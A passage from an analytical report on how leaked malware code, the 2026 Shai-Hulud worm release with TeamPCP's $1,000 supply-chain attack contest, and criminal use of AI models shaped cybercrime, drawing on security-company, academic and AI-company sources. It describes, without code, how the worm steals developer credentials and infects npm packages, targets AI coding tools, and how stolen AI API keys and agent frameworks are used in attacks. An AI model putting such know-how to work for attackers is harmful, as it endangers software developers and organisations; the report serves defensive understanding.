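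| LockBit 3.0 builder, 2022 | Cisco Talos | Rising numbers of variants, counted with other leaks | No separate measure | No separate measure |

### Renting the same tool to many customers

Crime-as-a-service spreads a tool without giving its source code away. Ransomware developers commonly recruit affiliates, who break into victims' networks, run the ransomware and share the ransom. Babuk's operators sought partners well before its source code leaked. CrowdStrike's *Hypervisor Jackpotting, Part 2* reports that they offered access to the ESXi version in March 2021 as part of a partnership, and that a victim appeared in May.

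Affiliates who rent ransomware can choose different victims and different ways into a network, but the program that locks the files stays much the same. Some of the visible differences between attacks are also built into the service. Babuk's ransom note, for example, gave each victim a separate web address for negotiations, so the same program would leave a different note for each victim.

Competition between sellers does not guarantee variety either. Exploit kits are packages that criminals install on a web server to attack the browsers of people who visit it. Kotov and Massacci, whose work Calleja and colleagues summarise, examined the source code of 30 kits from underground markets and found that they relied on a limited number of software flaws. A defender who fixed those few flaws would have blocked much of what all 30 kits could do.

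Suppliers may also keep some control over tools they have passed on. Liu and Wang found a set of OWARI samples that reported to 12 different control servers but all fetched files from the same download server. They suggested that either one group ran all 12 control servers, or the developer had hidden a back door in code that other people were using. In the second case, the seemingly independent operators would all have depended on one supplier.

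People who rent a program normally can't change it, and the supplier can update every customer's copy at once, while people who have the source code can change any part they understand. Renting should therefore keep attacks more alike than a leak does, but the difference shrinks if most people who obtain leaked code never alter it. Renting can also lead to a leak, as it did when LockBit's affiliates posted its builder.

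### Do leaks cause variety?

More variants usually appear after a leak, but that doesn't prove that the leak caused them, because criminals have most reason to copy programs that already work well. Mirai was already spreading and attracting attention when its code was released, and Liu and Wang attribute its many imitators to both its success and the release. These came only weeks apart, so the sample counts cannot show how many imitators Mirai would have inspired if its code had stayed private. Some botnets, such as Hajime and Reaper, borrowed only ideas or pieces of code from Mirai.

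Cozzi lists several possible reasons for the growth in device malware after 2016, including researchers' wider use of honeypots, which are decoy devices set up to attract attacks. More honeypots would have collected more malware samples even if attackers had done nothing new.

The method of counting variants also makes leaked families look more varied than secret ones. It relies on function names left in the files and on published source code, so variants are easier to recognise when a family's code is public. The 1,685 Hajime samples lacked these names, and the researchers could identify only one variant, but Hajime may have had many more.

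Babuk offers better evidence of cause and effect, because SentinelOne could trace distinctive text and function names from the leaked code into later programs. Conti may also have used the Babuk code to fix its ESXi program. Leaked chats from around early 2021 show that the gang was struggling to get the program to work, and a working version appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak.

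SentinelOne also considered whether Babuk, Conti and REvil had instead shared code privately or hired the same outside developer, since few people write ransomware for Linux. REvil was using an ESXi program by June 2021, before Babuk's source code leaked, but it is uncertain whether that program is connected to the later Babuk-like sample. Similar code can also mislead investigators. Some reports blamed Babuk for the ESXiArgs attacks of February 2023, but SentinelOne found little in common between the two beyond a piece of freely available encryption code.

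The leak also did not determine what every group did. Most of the known ransomware based on Babuk took a year or more to appear, so access to the code was not enough by itself. Other major groups, including LockBit, Black Basta and Hive, had ESXi programs with no obvious similarity to Babuk's. Without the leak, some of the groups that used Babuk might have written something different, and ransomware might have been more varied overall.

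Many descendants also behave alike. Before comparing code, Cozzi and the other researchers tried to sort device malware partly by what each sample did on a test machine. Variants of the same family often behaved identically or so similarly that the method could hardly tell them apart. Most Mirai variants went through the same stages, from contacting a control server to scanning for more devices and launching floods of traffic. Tests like these can miss behavior because some samples fail to run and others wait for commands that never come. Still, the result suggests that counting variants greatly overstates how many different things they do.

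Much depends on what people do with leaked code. Suppose 20 attackers use four programs, with five on each. A fifth program then leaks, and 20 newcomers start using it.

| Situation | Attackers | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 20 | 4 |
| All the newcomers use the leaked program unchanged | 40 | 3.2 |
| The newcomers change only the name, each choosing a different one, and analysts count names | 40 | 13.3 |
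| The newcomers make four versions that do different things, with five attackers on each | 40 | 8 |

If the newcomers change nothing, the number of attackers doubles but variety falls. If they change only the name, analysts who count names will report that variety has more than tripled. Real variety doubles only if some newcomers make the program do something new.

Mirai's history shows all of these outcomes. Many samples kept the original set of attack commands, and many had new names that meant little, but a few developers added methods or adapted the code to new devices. Their changes will barely affect the effective number, even though they may matter most to defenders. An ordinary leak gives other people little reason to make such changes, since nobody is offering a reward for improvements. In 2026, however, a group did offer one, in a contest around the released code of the Shai-Hulud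 worm.

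## What happened when a worm's code was released with a prize in 2026?

Programmers usually build software partly from ready-made components, called packages, which they download from public libraries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone who gets harmful code into a popular package can reach everyone who installs it. Attacks that reach victims through software they already trust are called supply-chain attacks. The Shai-Hulud worm carries them out automatically by stealing programmers' login credentials and using them to infect the packages those programmers maintain.

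### The worm before the contest

By 23 September 2025, researchers had found Shai-Hulud in more than 180 npm packages, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025). A second wave followed in November. Paganini's *Shai-Hulud worm copycats emerge after source code leak* (2026) says it hit hundreds of packages, but SC Media's *TeamPCP releases 'vibe coded' Shai-Hulud source code, issues challenge* puts the total for the two waves in the tens of thousands.

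KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that TeamPCP, the group behind the 2026 contest, became known in late 2025 for hiding malicious code in free software and extorting its victims. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, cites research that traces the group's attacks back to 2020. In March 2026 the group attacked Trivy, a program that checks other software for security flaws, and LiteLLM, which connects users to more than 100 AI models. In May a new version of the worm, often called Mini Shai-Hulud, infected TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, and spread to packages from the AI company Mistral and others. The security company Dataminr counted 172 affected packages, while Risky Bulletin's *Shai-Hulud goes open-source* reports almost 400.

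The security company OX Security believes that someone other than TeamPCP wrote the 2025 original. Its research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, told SC Media that TeamPCP had probably turned the original's scrambled code into readable source code and then modified it, which AI now makes easy. That is a guess, but the two versions did differ. The new one no longer used a ready-made tool to search for secrets. It sent stolen data to the group's own server as well as to GitHub, and encrypted what it posted on GitHub so that only the group could read it. TeamPCP made these changes before it released any source code or offered a prize.

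### Free code and a $1,000 prize

On 12 May 2026 the worm's source code appeared on GitHub. GitHub soon removed it, but Datadog Security Labs found that other users had already copied it. The Register (2026) quotes the note that came with the code: "Is it vibe coded? Yes. Does it work? Let results speak." Vibe coding means writing software by describing it to an AI model, with little attention to the code itself.

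At about the same time, TeamPCP and a site using the name of BreachForums, a forum for trading stolen data, announced a contest. The prize for the biggest supply-chain attack using Shai-Hulud was $1,000 in Monero, a cryptocurrency. Dataminr describes the site as a clone of BreachForums with about 300,000 registered users.

Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Dataminr dates both the code's release and the contest to 12 May, while OX Security places the contest shortly after the release. *TeamPCP and BreachForums Launch $1,000 Contest for Supply Chain Attacks* (Gooding, 2026) described the contest on 14 May, so it opened within two days of the release. Risky Bulletin dates the release to two days after the TanStack attack, but it refers to a copy on the forum, which may have been posted later than the one on GitHub. It also gives the prize as $10,000, but $1,000 is much more likely to be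 right because Gooding and Dataminr both give that figure and reproduce screenshots of the announcement.

Entrants had to use Shai-Hulud and supply proof of access. The organisers would rank them by the total weekly and monthly downloads of the packages they compromised, so ten packages with 100,000 weekly downloads each would score as much as one with a million. Gooding points out that this gave entrants a reason to attack many packages rather than pursue only one famous one.

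The organisers of the article contests on Exploit and XSS had asked for original methods, but TeamPCP told entrants which tool to use, let them choose the targets, and gave no points for novelty. If 20 entrants had each infected a different package with the unaltered worm, the effective number of types would have been 20 counted by package but 1 counted by program. In SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm's Source Code*, Ben Ronallo of the security company Black Duck predicted that the release and the contest would together bring "a period of innovation". The rules did little to encourage innovation, although some entrants might have had to alter the worm to get it past defences that could already detect it.

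The $1,000 prize was a fortieth of the fund that XSS had offered in 2022, and within days TeamPCP was asking at least $50,000 for data stolen from GitHub. In messages that Dataminr quotes, the group called the prize money "just like participation trophy" and promised to pay "way more" for a good find. It intended to buy any valuable access that entrants obtained. Its partner Vect, a ransomware group that was reportedly extorting victims of TeamPCP's earlier attacks, could use such access. So the contest was partly a way to recruit, as REvil's had been, and partly an offer to buy stolen access. Gooding doubted that the prize would tempt skilled attackers, who could earn far more from the access itself, but thought it might attract reckless ones.

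TeamPCP may also have released the code so that copycat attacks would make its own harder to trace. Security Boulevard's *TeamPCP Takes Cover by Releasing Source Code on GitHub, Spurs Copycats* (2026) reports this suggestion from OX Security. Risky Bulletin attributes the same motive to Mirai's author but doubts that the tactic would work for TeamPCP, because earlier attacks had left so much evidence. It also raises the possibility that a rival posing as the group published the code. That seems unlikely because, although a rival could have stolen the code, the contest announcement came from TeamPCP's own Telegram account.

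No winner is publicly known. KrebsOnSecurity's long article about TeamPCP, published in late August, describes the rules and the prize but mentions neither a winner nor a payment. Some people may still have entered, since the group could have bought access from them privately.

### The first copies

Other people began to change the code almost at once. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* describes a GitHub user who proposed an addition that would let the worm run on FreeBSD, an operating system the released version did not support. This was functional variation, but OX Security could not tell whether the user belonged to TeamPCP. Early reports conflicted over whether attackers were using the modified copies. SecurityWeek cited OX Security as saying they already were, but the company told SC Media that it had seen no such attacks.

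The first clear copycat appeared the following week. OX Security's *New Actors Deploy Shai-Hulud Clones* describes four malicious packages that a single user uploaded to npm. Only one contained Shai-Hulud, and the user had changed its server and encryption key but little else in the code. Two of the other packages stole credentials or cryptocurrency wallets, and the last turned victims' computers into a botnet for flooding websites with traffic. Little of the variety among the four packages came from the released worm.

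OX Security thought the contest had probably inspired the copy, but the user's choice of target doesn't fit that idea very well. The user's four packages were all new, some with names similar to those of popular ones, so they could catch only people who made a mistake. The Hacker News (2026) reports 825 downloads for the one that carried the worm. Someone trying to win would have needed to get into an established package, and the most popular of those have millions of downloads a week.

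A far larger attack on 19 May hit packages from AntV, a family of charting tools. The security company Flashpoint counted 637 malicious versions of 323 packages, all published within 22 minutes. Flashpoint blamed TeamPCP, and Unit 42 also attributes the May waves to that group. Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* instead attributes the AntV attack with high confidence to copycats using the released code.

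The known effect of the release depends on who attacked AntV, which is disputed. If copycats did, the release led to one of the largest attacks of the year within a week. If TeamPCP did, the best-documented result of the release in May was a single package with 825 downloads.

### Did the contest lead to the GitHub breach?

Also on 19 May, TeamPCP announced that it had access to about 4,000 of GitHub's private repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. GitHub confirmed a breach of about 3,800. According to Cynet's *Supply Chain Games*, the TanStack attack led to an infected add-on for a popular code editor, which a GitHub employee then installed. The TanStack attack came before the source code was public and before the contest opened. This order suggests that the contest did not lead to the breach, although *Supply Chain Games* argues that it did. Otto lists GitHub among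 the victims of the Trivy attack in March, which would place the origin of the breach even earlier.

The seller of the data was TeamPCP, not a contestant. A contestant could have carried out one of the later steps, but nobody has published evidence of this. Cynet also describes the contest and the breach as weeks apart, but they were announced only about a week apart.

### Miasma

On 1 June an attacker put malware called Miasma into at least 32 npm packages belonging to the software company Red Hat, according to Unit 42. Miasma then reached Microsoft, and GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four of Microsoft's accounts. Pluto Security's *The Fall of TeamPCP* (2026) dates this to 5 June, and Constantin (2026) reported it the next day in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*.

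Pluto Security attributes Miasma to a separate group that built its own tools on TeamPCP's released code. If so, Miasma is the most serious known descendant of Shai-Hulud, and its makers did much more with the code than the mid-May copycat did. Miasma hit new victims but, like Shai-Hulud, spread by itself and stole developers' credentials. Constantin notes that it targeted people who use AI coding tools such as Claude Code, but OX Security had already found code aimed at Claude Code in the version that TeamPCP released.

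The attack on Microsoft also required more than source code. Constantin reports that the attackers used credentials compromised earlier. In May TeamPCP had infected durabletask, a Microsoft package, and the security researcher Paul McCarty noted that the same project was at the centre of the June incident. The makers of Miasma may have obtained access that TeamPCP had stolen, or the two groups may be more closely connected than Pluto Security believes. Nobody has linked Miasma to a contest entry.

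### September and November

In early September, 111 days after the AntV attack, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security found four newly infected npm packages. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that the malware was identical to the file used against AntV. It still got past the automatic scanning that npm had introduced in the meantime.

SecurityWeek, summarising Datadog's analysis, explains that building the worm twice from the released source code produces two different files. The file in the September packages exactly matched the one from May, so whoever was behind those packages probably reused the finished file. Anyone who had kept an infected AntV package could have done that, even if TeamPCP had never published its source code. This variation between builds also inflates counts of samples.

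On 6 November, Pandya (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem*, described a descendant of the worm in a package for the Ruby programming language. It targeted another community of programmers but still stole credentials and interfered with AI coding tools. It could also delete files if the owner of a stolen GitHub credential cancelled that credential. It is unclear whether this feature was new, because Dataminr says that TeamPCP had removed a similar one from the version it released, but SecurityWeek's summary of the released code mentions one.

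| Appearance in 2026 | What changed | Link to the released code |
|---|---|---|
| May, one new npm package | The server and the encryption key | Almost an exact copy, according to OX Security |
| 19 May, 323 AntV packages | The targets | Disputed between Flare and Flashpoint |
| June, Red Hat and Microsoft | The tools and the targets | Built on it, according to Pluto Security |
| September, four npm packages | Nothing in the malware | Perhaps none |
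| November, one Ruby package | The programming language, and perhaps the deletion of files | A descendant of the worm, according to Pandya |

### The arrests in Australia

On 26 August Australian police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, and charged them with a total of 14 offences. Police allege that TeamPCP's code potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of more than 500,000 credentials (Vicens, 2026, *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*). Pluto Security notes that these totals nearly match those TeamPCP's leader gave in an interview in May. It thinks the police and the group were both repeating figures that were already public, in which case the police statement does not confirm them.

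The case has so far revealed little about the contest. A transcript of the press conference, ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), shows that these were the first arrests in an investigation that began in April, a month before the contest. Officials said more arrests might follow but did not mention the contest. They alleged that the group had developed the malware used in its attacks, but their account focused on the campaign that began in March 2026, so it doesn't settle who wrote the 2025 version of Shai-Hulud.

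An FBI official called the 21-year-old the group's alleged leader. In early July, the man told KrebsOnSecurity that he had stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP in March and that at least one other person had since taken over. If that is true, someone else ran the contest. He made the claim weeks before his arrest, though he already had good reason to play down his role. Pluto Security distrusts the claim, partly because it mistakenly believes he made it after the arrest.

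TeamPCP may also not be a single group with a fixed membership. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, described it to KrebsOnSecurity as "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" with one person at its centre. In such a community, it is hard to distinguish a member's new attack from an outsider's copy, so any count of the worm's descendants depends on which attacks are classed as copies.

People kept using the worm after the arrests, and the September packages appeared less than two weeks later. Eriksen had predicted this, telling Otto that "there will be another TeamPCP" because the conditions that produced the group had not changed.

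### Separating the causes

The release of the code is the most likely cause of later attacks. The mid-May copycat used an almost exact copy of the code, and Miasma was probably based on it too. Many variants of Mirai and Babuk also appeared after their code became public, without any prize, so some copying of Shai-Hulud was likely even without a contest.

There is much less evidence that the contest made a difference, and it consists mainly of timing and OX Security's opinion about one package. Better evidence would be a submitted entry, a payment, or a series of attacks by outsiders that fitted the scoring rules. The AntV attack fitted those rules well because it hit hundreds of packages at once, but most of the companies that investigated it think the contest's organiser was responsible. The contest may still have made the release better known, but news reports generally covered the two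 together, so no one can tell how many people would have downloaded the code without the prize.

AI's contribution is even harder to establish. TeamPCP said in an advertisement that the worm was vibe coded, but it did not say which model it had used or how much of the work the model had done. Eriksen told KrebsOnSecurity that attackers once needed considerable skill to turn a published technique into a working campaign, and that language models have "compressed that gap significantly". This is an experienced researcher's judgement, not a measurement. The mid-May copycat is a poor example of it, because someone who changes only a server and a key needs little help from AI.

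Outsiders took days to use Shai-Hulud, whereas most of the known ransomware based on Babuk took a year or more to appear. AI might explain some of that difference, but TeamPCP also published detailed instructions with its code, and uploading a package to npm is far easier than breaking into a company and holding its servers to ransom. A fair comparison would need a similar worm released before capable AI models existed.

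Even if AI wrote most of the worm, it did not necessarily make attacks more varied. Most of Shai-Hulud's known descendants reached new victims but did little that was new. The worm had also changed substantially between November 2025 and May 2026 without a prize or an official release, so later changes may not have resulted from either.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from security companies. They have the best view of the attacks, but they also sell protection against them and often publish within hours, before they can check who was responsible. Unit 42 says copycats have made it harder to attribute attacks to TeamPCP, which is what OX Security suspected the group wanted.

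Defences also changed during these months. KrebsOnSecurity reports that in late July GitHub added a three-day delay before one of its tools automatically installs new package versions, and that npm began scanning packages as they arrived. If fewer descendants of the worm appeared after June, these measures may be the reason, rather than a lack of interest in the code or the prize.

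## What are criminal communities using AI for?

TeamPCP's statement that it vibe coded its version of Shai-Hulud is one group's claim about one program. Researchers have studied criminals' use of AI more broadly by reading open forums, recovering the records that AI tools leave on attackers' computers, and examining accounts that AI companies have banned. Their findings consistently show that many attackers now use AI to write code, but conflict on how much it helps beginners and how far it has changed cybercrime.

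### A study of open forums

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found no earlier study of AI use across whole criminal communities. One earlier forum study they cite analysed 160 threads. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. This total overstates how much of the discussion was about AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt", and one matching post was enough to include a whole thread.

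The researchers chose 3,203 of the threads for close reading. They drew 600 from random samples, half spread across forums and dates and half across topics. An AI model running on their own computers picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about vibe coding or hacking with AI. About four in five of its choices were relevant, but it almost always misclassified them, for instance on whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. The researchers therefore can't say how many people AI helped in this way. The model's choices alone would also have been misleading, because they were mostly long discussions of coding, while the random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

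Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person could run a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a package of AI agents that does most of the work now divided among specialists. Agents are AI models that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as answer questions. In "Vibercrime", criminals adopt AI piecemeal, and the business of cybercrime stays much the same. Skilled programmers save some time but spend part of it checking the results, and beginners enter the trade with fragile programs they don't understand.

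The forums looked more like the Vibercrime scenario. But even that scenario assumed AI would make it easier for beginners to start, and Hughes and colleagues found little sign of this before 2026. The people who benefited could usually program already. They used chatbots in place of web searches and reference sheets, often for their day jobs or hobbies. Several said users had to know what to ask for and be able to recognise a mistake when the program broke. More experienced members often mocked those who posted AI-written attack tools, and one wrote that a security analyst facing such tools would be "celebrating".

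Beginners needed AI less than outsiders might expect, because the forums already offered ready-made scripts, either for sale or free once they had become less effective. Newcomers also valued the company of other members and didn't want to learn from a chatbot. Tools that speed up programming did little for criminal businesses, because most of their technical work was already automated and the harder tasks were finding customers, running servers and turning stolen goods into cash.

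The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. They also saw little sharing of prompts for writing malware, although people who make images or music with AI have built thriving communities around shared prompts. Without shared prompts, other offenders can't easily repeat what one person did with a model, though they can still copy the finished program, as they did with Mirai and Babuk.

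Criminal communities had adopted AI mainly for fraud and for schemes that repeatedly earn small sums. Members used it to fill websites with text to earn advertising revenue, write e-books, run social media bots, and produce messages, pictures and cloned voices for romance scams. Most of these schemes still needed a lot of human work, and many brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

AI was also undermining some of the same schemes. Website owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and published even more pages to try to compensate. Some romance scammers said they were losing potential victims to chatbots. Hughes and colleagues were more worried about harassment, including a service that sold fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each.

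### How much can silence prove?

The researchers acknowledge that they can't see invitation-only groups by studying open forums, and that people who profit from a method have good reason not to post it. But they argue that a real breakthrough would have led someone to sell tools, services or guides based on it, as happened with earlier innovations. They found almost nothing of the kind for running botnets, ransomware or traffic-flooding attacks.

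That argument is weaker for AI than for malware, because buyers can't easily make malware themselves, but anyone can subscribe to a mainstream AI model. Hughes and colleagues noticed that when members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, so no market for such bots developed. The same could have happened with other uses of AI.

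They also interpret a lack of discussion differently depending on the subject. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which they take as a possible sign that the method had begun to work well and people had less to ask. For hacking, they treat the lack of discussion as a sign that AI wasn't helping much. The difference is defensible, because members reported successes with articles before discussion declined, but reported no such early successes with hacking. But it means that a drop in the number of threads isn't enough to show that use has dropped.

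### What changed in 2026

The study's extension to 10 July 2026 added 77,395 threads from seven months to the 97,895 from the preceding three years, for a total of 175,290. Members were probably talking about AI much more, though some of the increase may come from changes in which forums the archive covered.

From January, many forum members took up vibe coding, mostly with Anthropic's Claude, as programmers in legitimate companies were doing too. They still used it mainly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Many people announced programs they had finished with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Prices for software work were falling, and the researchers concluded that AI help had become "a new baseline rather than a gold rush".

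The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier period. Hughes and colleagues read 575 threads, of which their AI model picked 548, so at most 27 came only from the other samples. They warned that the model's selection exaggerates the importance of vibe coding. A sharp rise in threads mentioning Claude in early 2026 supports the view that use grew, but the threads they read don't reliably show how common vibe coding became compared with other uses.

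The researchers told governments and companies "don't panic", but they based this advice on data that end in July, two months before British officials began to see more attacks that used AI.

### Attackers' own records

Cisco Talos obtained records of what attackers typed into AI coding tools, along with the resulting files and programs. These records are more direct evidence than forum posts, which show what people choose to tell others. The tools keep such records on the user's computer, and according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed them online by mistake.

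*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) sorts criminal uses of AI into three kinds: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and looking for security flaws. Talos calls its collection "significant" but doesn't say how many attackers or conversations it contains, so the cases show what is possible but not how common these uses are.

In one case, a man who knew the bulk email business well but could hardly program had AI build and run a platform for emailing tens of millions of addresses. He often gave it instructions as short as "u do it". The platform worked, but not well. Its messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the period the records cover, its statistics contradicted one another, and the AI spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced.

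A French-speaking attacker used AI to turn published research on a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords and source code. The target list held 9,180 internet hosts, and the recovered files appeared to contain data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. Biasini rates the attacker as a beginner-to-intermediate programmer who is more capable at running an intrusion, and found no sign of original research. AI let this attacker do something that would otherwise have taken more programming skill, but it added no new flaw to those attackers already knew about.

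Other people got less from the models. A Brazilian Portuguese speaker had AI carry out more than 500 commands, but one of the resulting programs tried about 1.9 million passwords without logging in once. Another person kept telling the model to "be creative" in finding flaws but gave it no direction. By contrast, Hephaestus, a collection of AI agents, let its operators go from choosing a victim to securing lasting access with nobody at the keyboard. The operators broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Hephaestus is much closer to the Stand-Alone Complex than anything Hughes and colleagues found on the forums.

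In both the logs and the forums, skilled users got further with AI than beginners did. Biasini found that beginners could make malicious tools that technically worked but couldn't improve them much, while advanced users built "astonishing capabilities". Axios likewise reports that beginners struggled to get beyond making the tools for an attack. But "skilled" and "unskilled" are too crude to describe everyone in the logs. The email sender and the French-speaking attacker both knew their trade but lacked programming ability, which AI partly supplied. A test that recruits only complete beginners would not measure how much AI helps people like them.

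Hughes and colleagues found that the safeguards AI companies build into their models added enough cost and trouble to discourage large-scale misuse, whereas Biasini found that they gave little protection. The findings may differ partly because the two sources cover different people. Those who give up are likely to complain on a forum, but they leave few tools for Talos to recover and study.

Some of the people in the logs may not be criminals. Companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems, and Talos often couldn't tell whether someone had permission. Logs found on an attacker's machine also don't always show that AI was used in the attack. In the case of a botnet used to mine cryptocurrency, Talos could not connect the AI conversations directly to the mining software.

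### What AI companies see

AI companies can observe far more users than Talos can, but mostly on their own services. The most systematic count comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which examines 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE.

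People used Claude to help develop malware on 560 of the 832 accounts (67%), but used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network on only 54 (6.5%). Most people used AI to prepare for attacks rather than to conduct them. The malware category is broad and includes custom scripts and programs for managing accounts automatically. Hughes and colleagues would have counted some of that as ordinary coding or bot management, so the malware figure conflicts less than it appears to with the forum study, which covers much of the same period.

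Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, what the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also say that more people are using AI for attacks, but a rising share of risky accounts in the sample can't establish this. The company chose these 832 banned accounts because it had enough detail about what they had done, and left out others.

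Their finding about skill seems to contradict both Talos and the forum study. Technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But the score measures how worrying the activity was, so a beginner who asks for help with a dangerous task can score highly even if the attack fails, whereas Talos looked at whether people's tools worked well. The sample also included only people who had done enough to be banned and studied in detail, which excludes many of the failures that would make skill look more important.

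Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) goes further, claiming that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its examples include a lone French-speaking activist who attacked political parties and media organisations, and affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to release it. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

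These cases are good evidence that small groups can now do work that once took larger ones, but weaker evidence that skill no longer matters. One Chinese-speaking group attacked roughly 50 organisations and searched continuously for new flaws. Two of its members were university students of computing and communications, and one of them had interned at a security company. The cases fit the pattern in the Talos logs, in which people with some relevant ability gain the most. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found.

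Anthropic had made a similar claim in August 2025, saying that AI "lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime". Hughes and colleagues' forum data also cover that month but show little evidence of this, so dates alone can't explain the disagreement. Anthropic was describing a few serious cases, while the researchers were describing what large numbers of forum members said.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes people who added AI to their existing ways of working, including a scam network apparently based in Cambodia that wanted to work faster and make fewer errors. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mostly scams and covert attempts to influence public opinion. In an accompanying summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI says that offenders may use different AI models at different stages of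 an operation. Any single company may therefore see only part of what they do.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a shift towards the "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers. The previous report, from February, described productivity gains in researching victims, deceiving people and developing malware. The May report draws on Google's records of its own AI model and on investigations by Mandiant, the Google business that helps organisations after a breach.

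In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a means of attacking a previously unknown flaw, that it believed had been developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. The forum study included no such case. A single case doesn't contradict that study's general picture, but it does show that the absence of such accounts on open forums is weak evidence that they aren't happening.

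### The trade in AI access

Criminals also sell AI to one another. Until late 2024, sellers advertised chatbots supposedly made for crime on most of the major forums, but Hughes and colleagues found little evidence that buyers achieved anything with them. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product admitted that it contained hardly anything original. Trade in accounts on mainstream services has lasted longer, and since January 2026 forum members have complained that more sellers are offering Claude access they don't have. According to Anthropic, part of this market relies on thieves who collect API keys (codes that let software use a paid AI service), brokers who buy them, and resellers who offer cheap access until each key stops working. One group that advertised discounted Claude access secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their real Anthropic logins. A stolen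 key lets attackers work at the victim's expense and makes their activity look like the victim's. This also complicates AI companies' counts of banned or suspicious accounts, since some may belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

### More attacks in autumn 2026

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the clearest official sign that AI was adding to the number of attacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. Attackers were using frameworks that security professionals had designed to test defences, and running them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

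Three weeks earlier, the agency had sounded less certain. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks on such flaws. Both statements can be true, because the later one was about attacks carried out with AI, which may use flaws that have been public for years instead of the newly discovered ones that the earlier statement was about.

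AI-assisted attacks could rise without an increase in total attacks if existing criminals switch from ordinary tools to AI agents. The NCSC describes attackers as faster, cheaper to run and more persistent, so some growth in the total is likely, but "a marked rise" doesn't specify a starting level or a size.

The NCSC said more about whether the attacks were new than about how varied they were. It said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing previously out of reach. At the launch of the agency's annual report, its chief executive, Richard Horne, likewise said the danger arose "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of that report, the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals much.

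Old methods can still produce varied attacks if different people combine them differently or use them against new kinds of victim. We can't tell from the NCSC's statement whether this is happening, but the NCSC names Artex as the framework attracting most attention. If many of the new attackers use Artex, there could be more attacks and victims but less variety in the tools used. We also can't tell from Anthropic's count whether attackers are using new techniques, because Guru and colleagues defined the 482 techniques they observed using a catalogue of known ones.

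The rise is relevant to the choice between the two scenarios. Hephaestus belonged to one set of operators, but the frameworks the NCSC describes are widely available. Anyone who can download one and rent access to a model already has part of a "crime-gang-in-a-box". The evidence does not yet show the wider change that Hughes and colleagues had in mind, in which such packages replace the specialists and rental services that most criminals now depend on.

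### Weighing the accounts

Much of the disagreement comes from who was under observation. The table sets out what each source could see.

| Source | People or events observed | What it reports | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Members of open forums | 175,290 threads in all; 3,203 chosen for close reading, then 575 more | November 2022 to July 2026 |
| Biasini | Attackers who exposed their AI records | Selected cases, with no total | Published August 2026 |
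| Guru and colleagues | Banned Claude users with detailed records | 832 accounts and 13,873 actions | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Anthropic | The most notable misuse of Claude | Selected cases | December 2025 to August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Misuse of OpenAI's models | Selected cases, mostly scams and influence operations | Published February 2026 |
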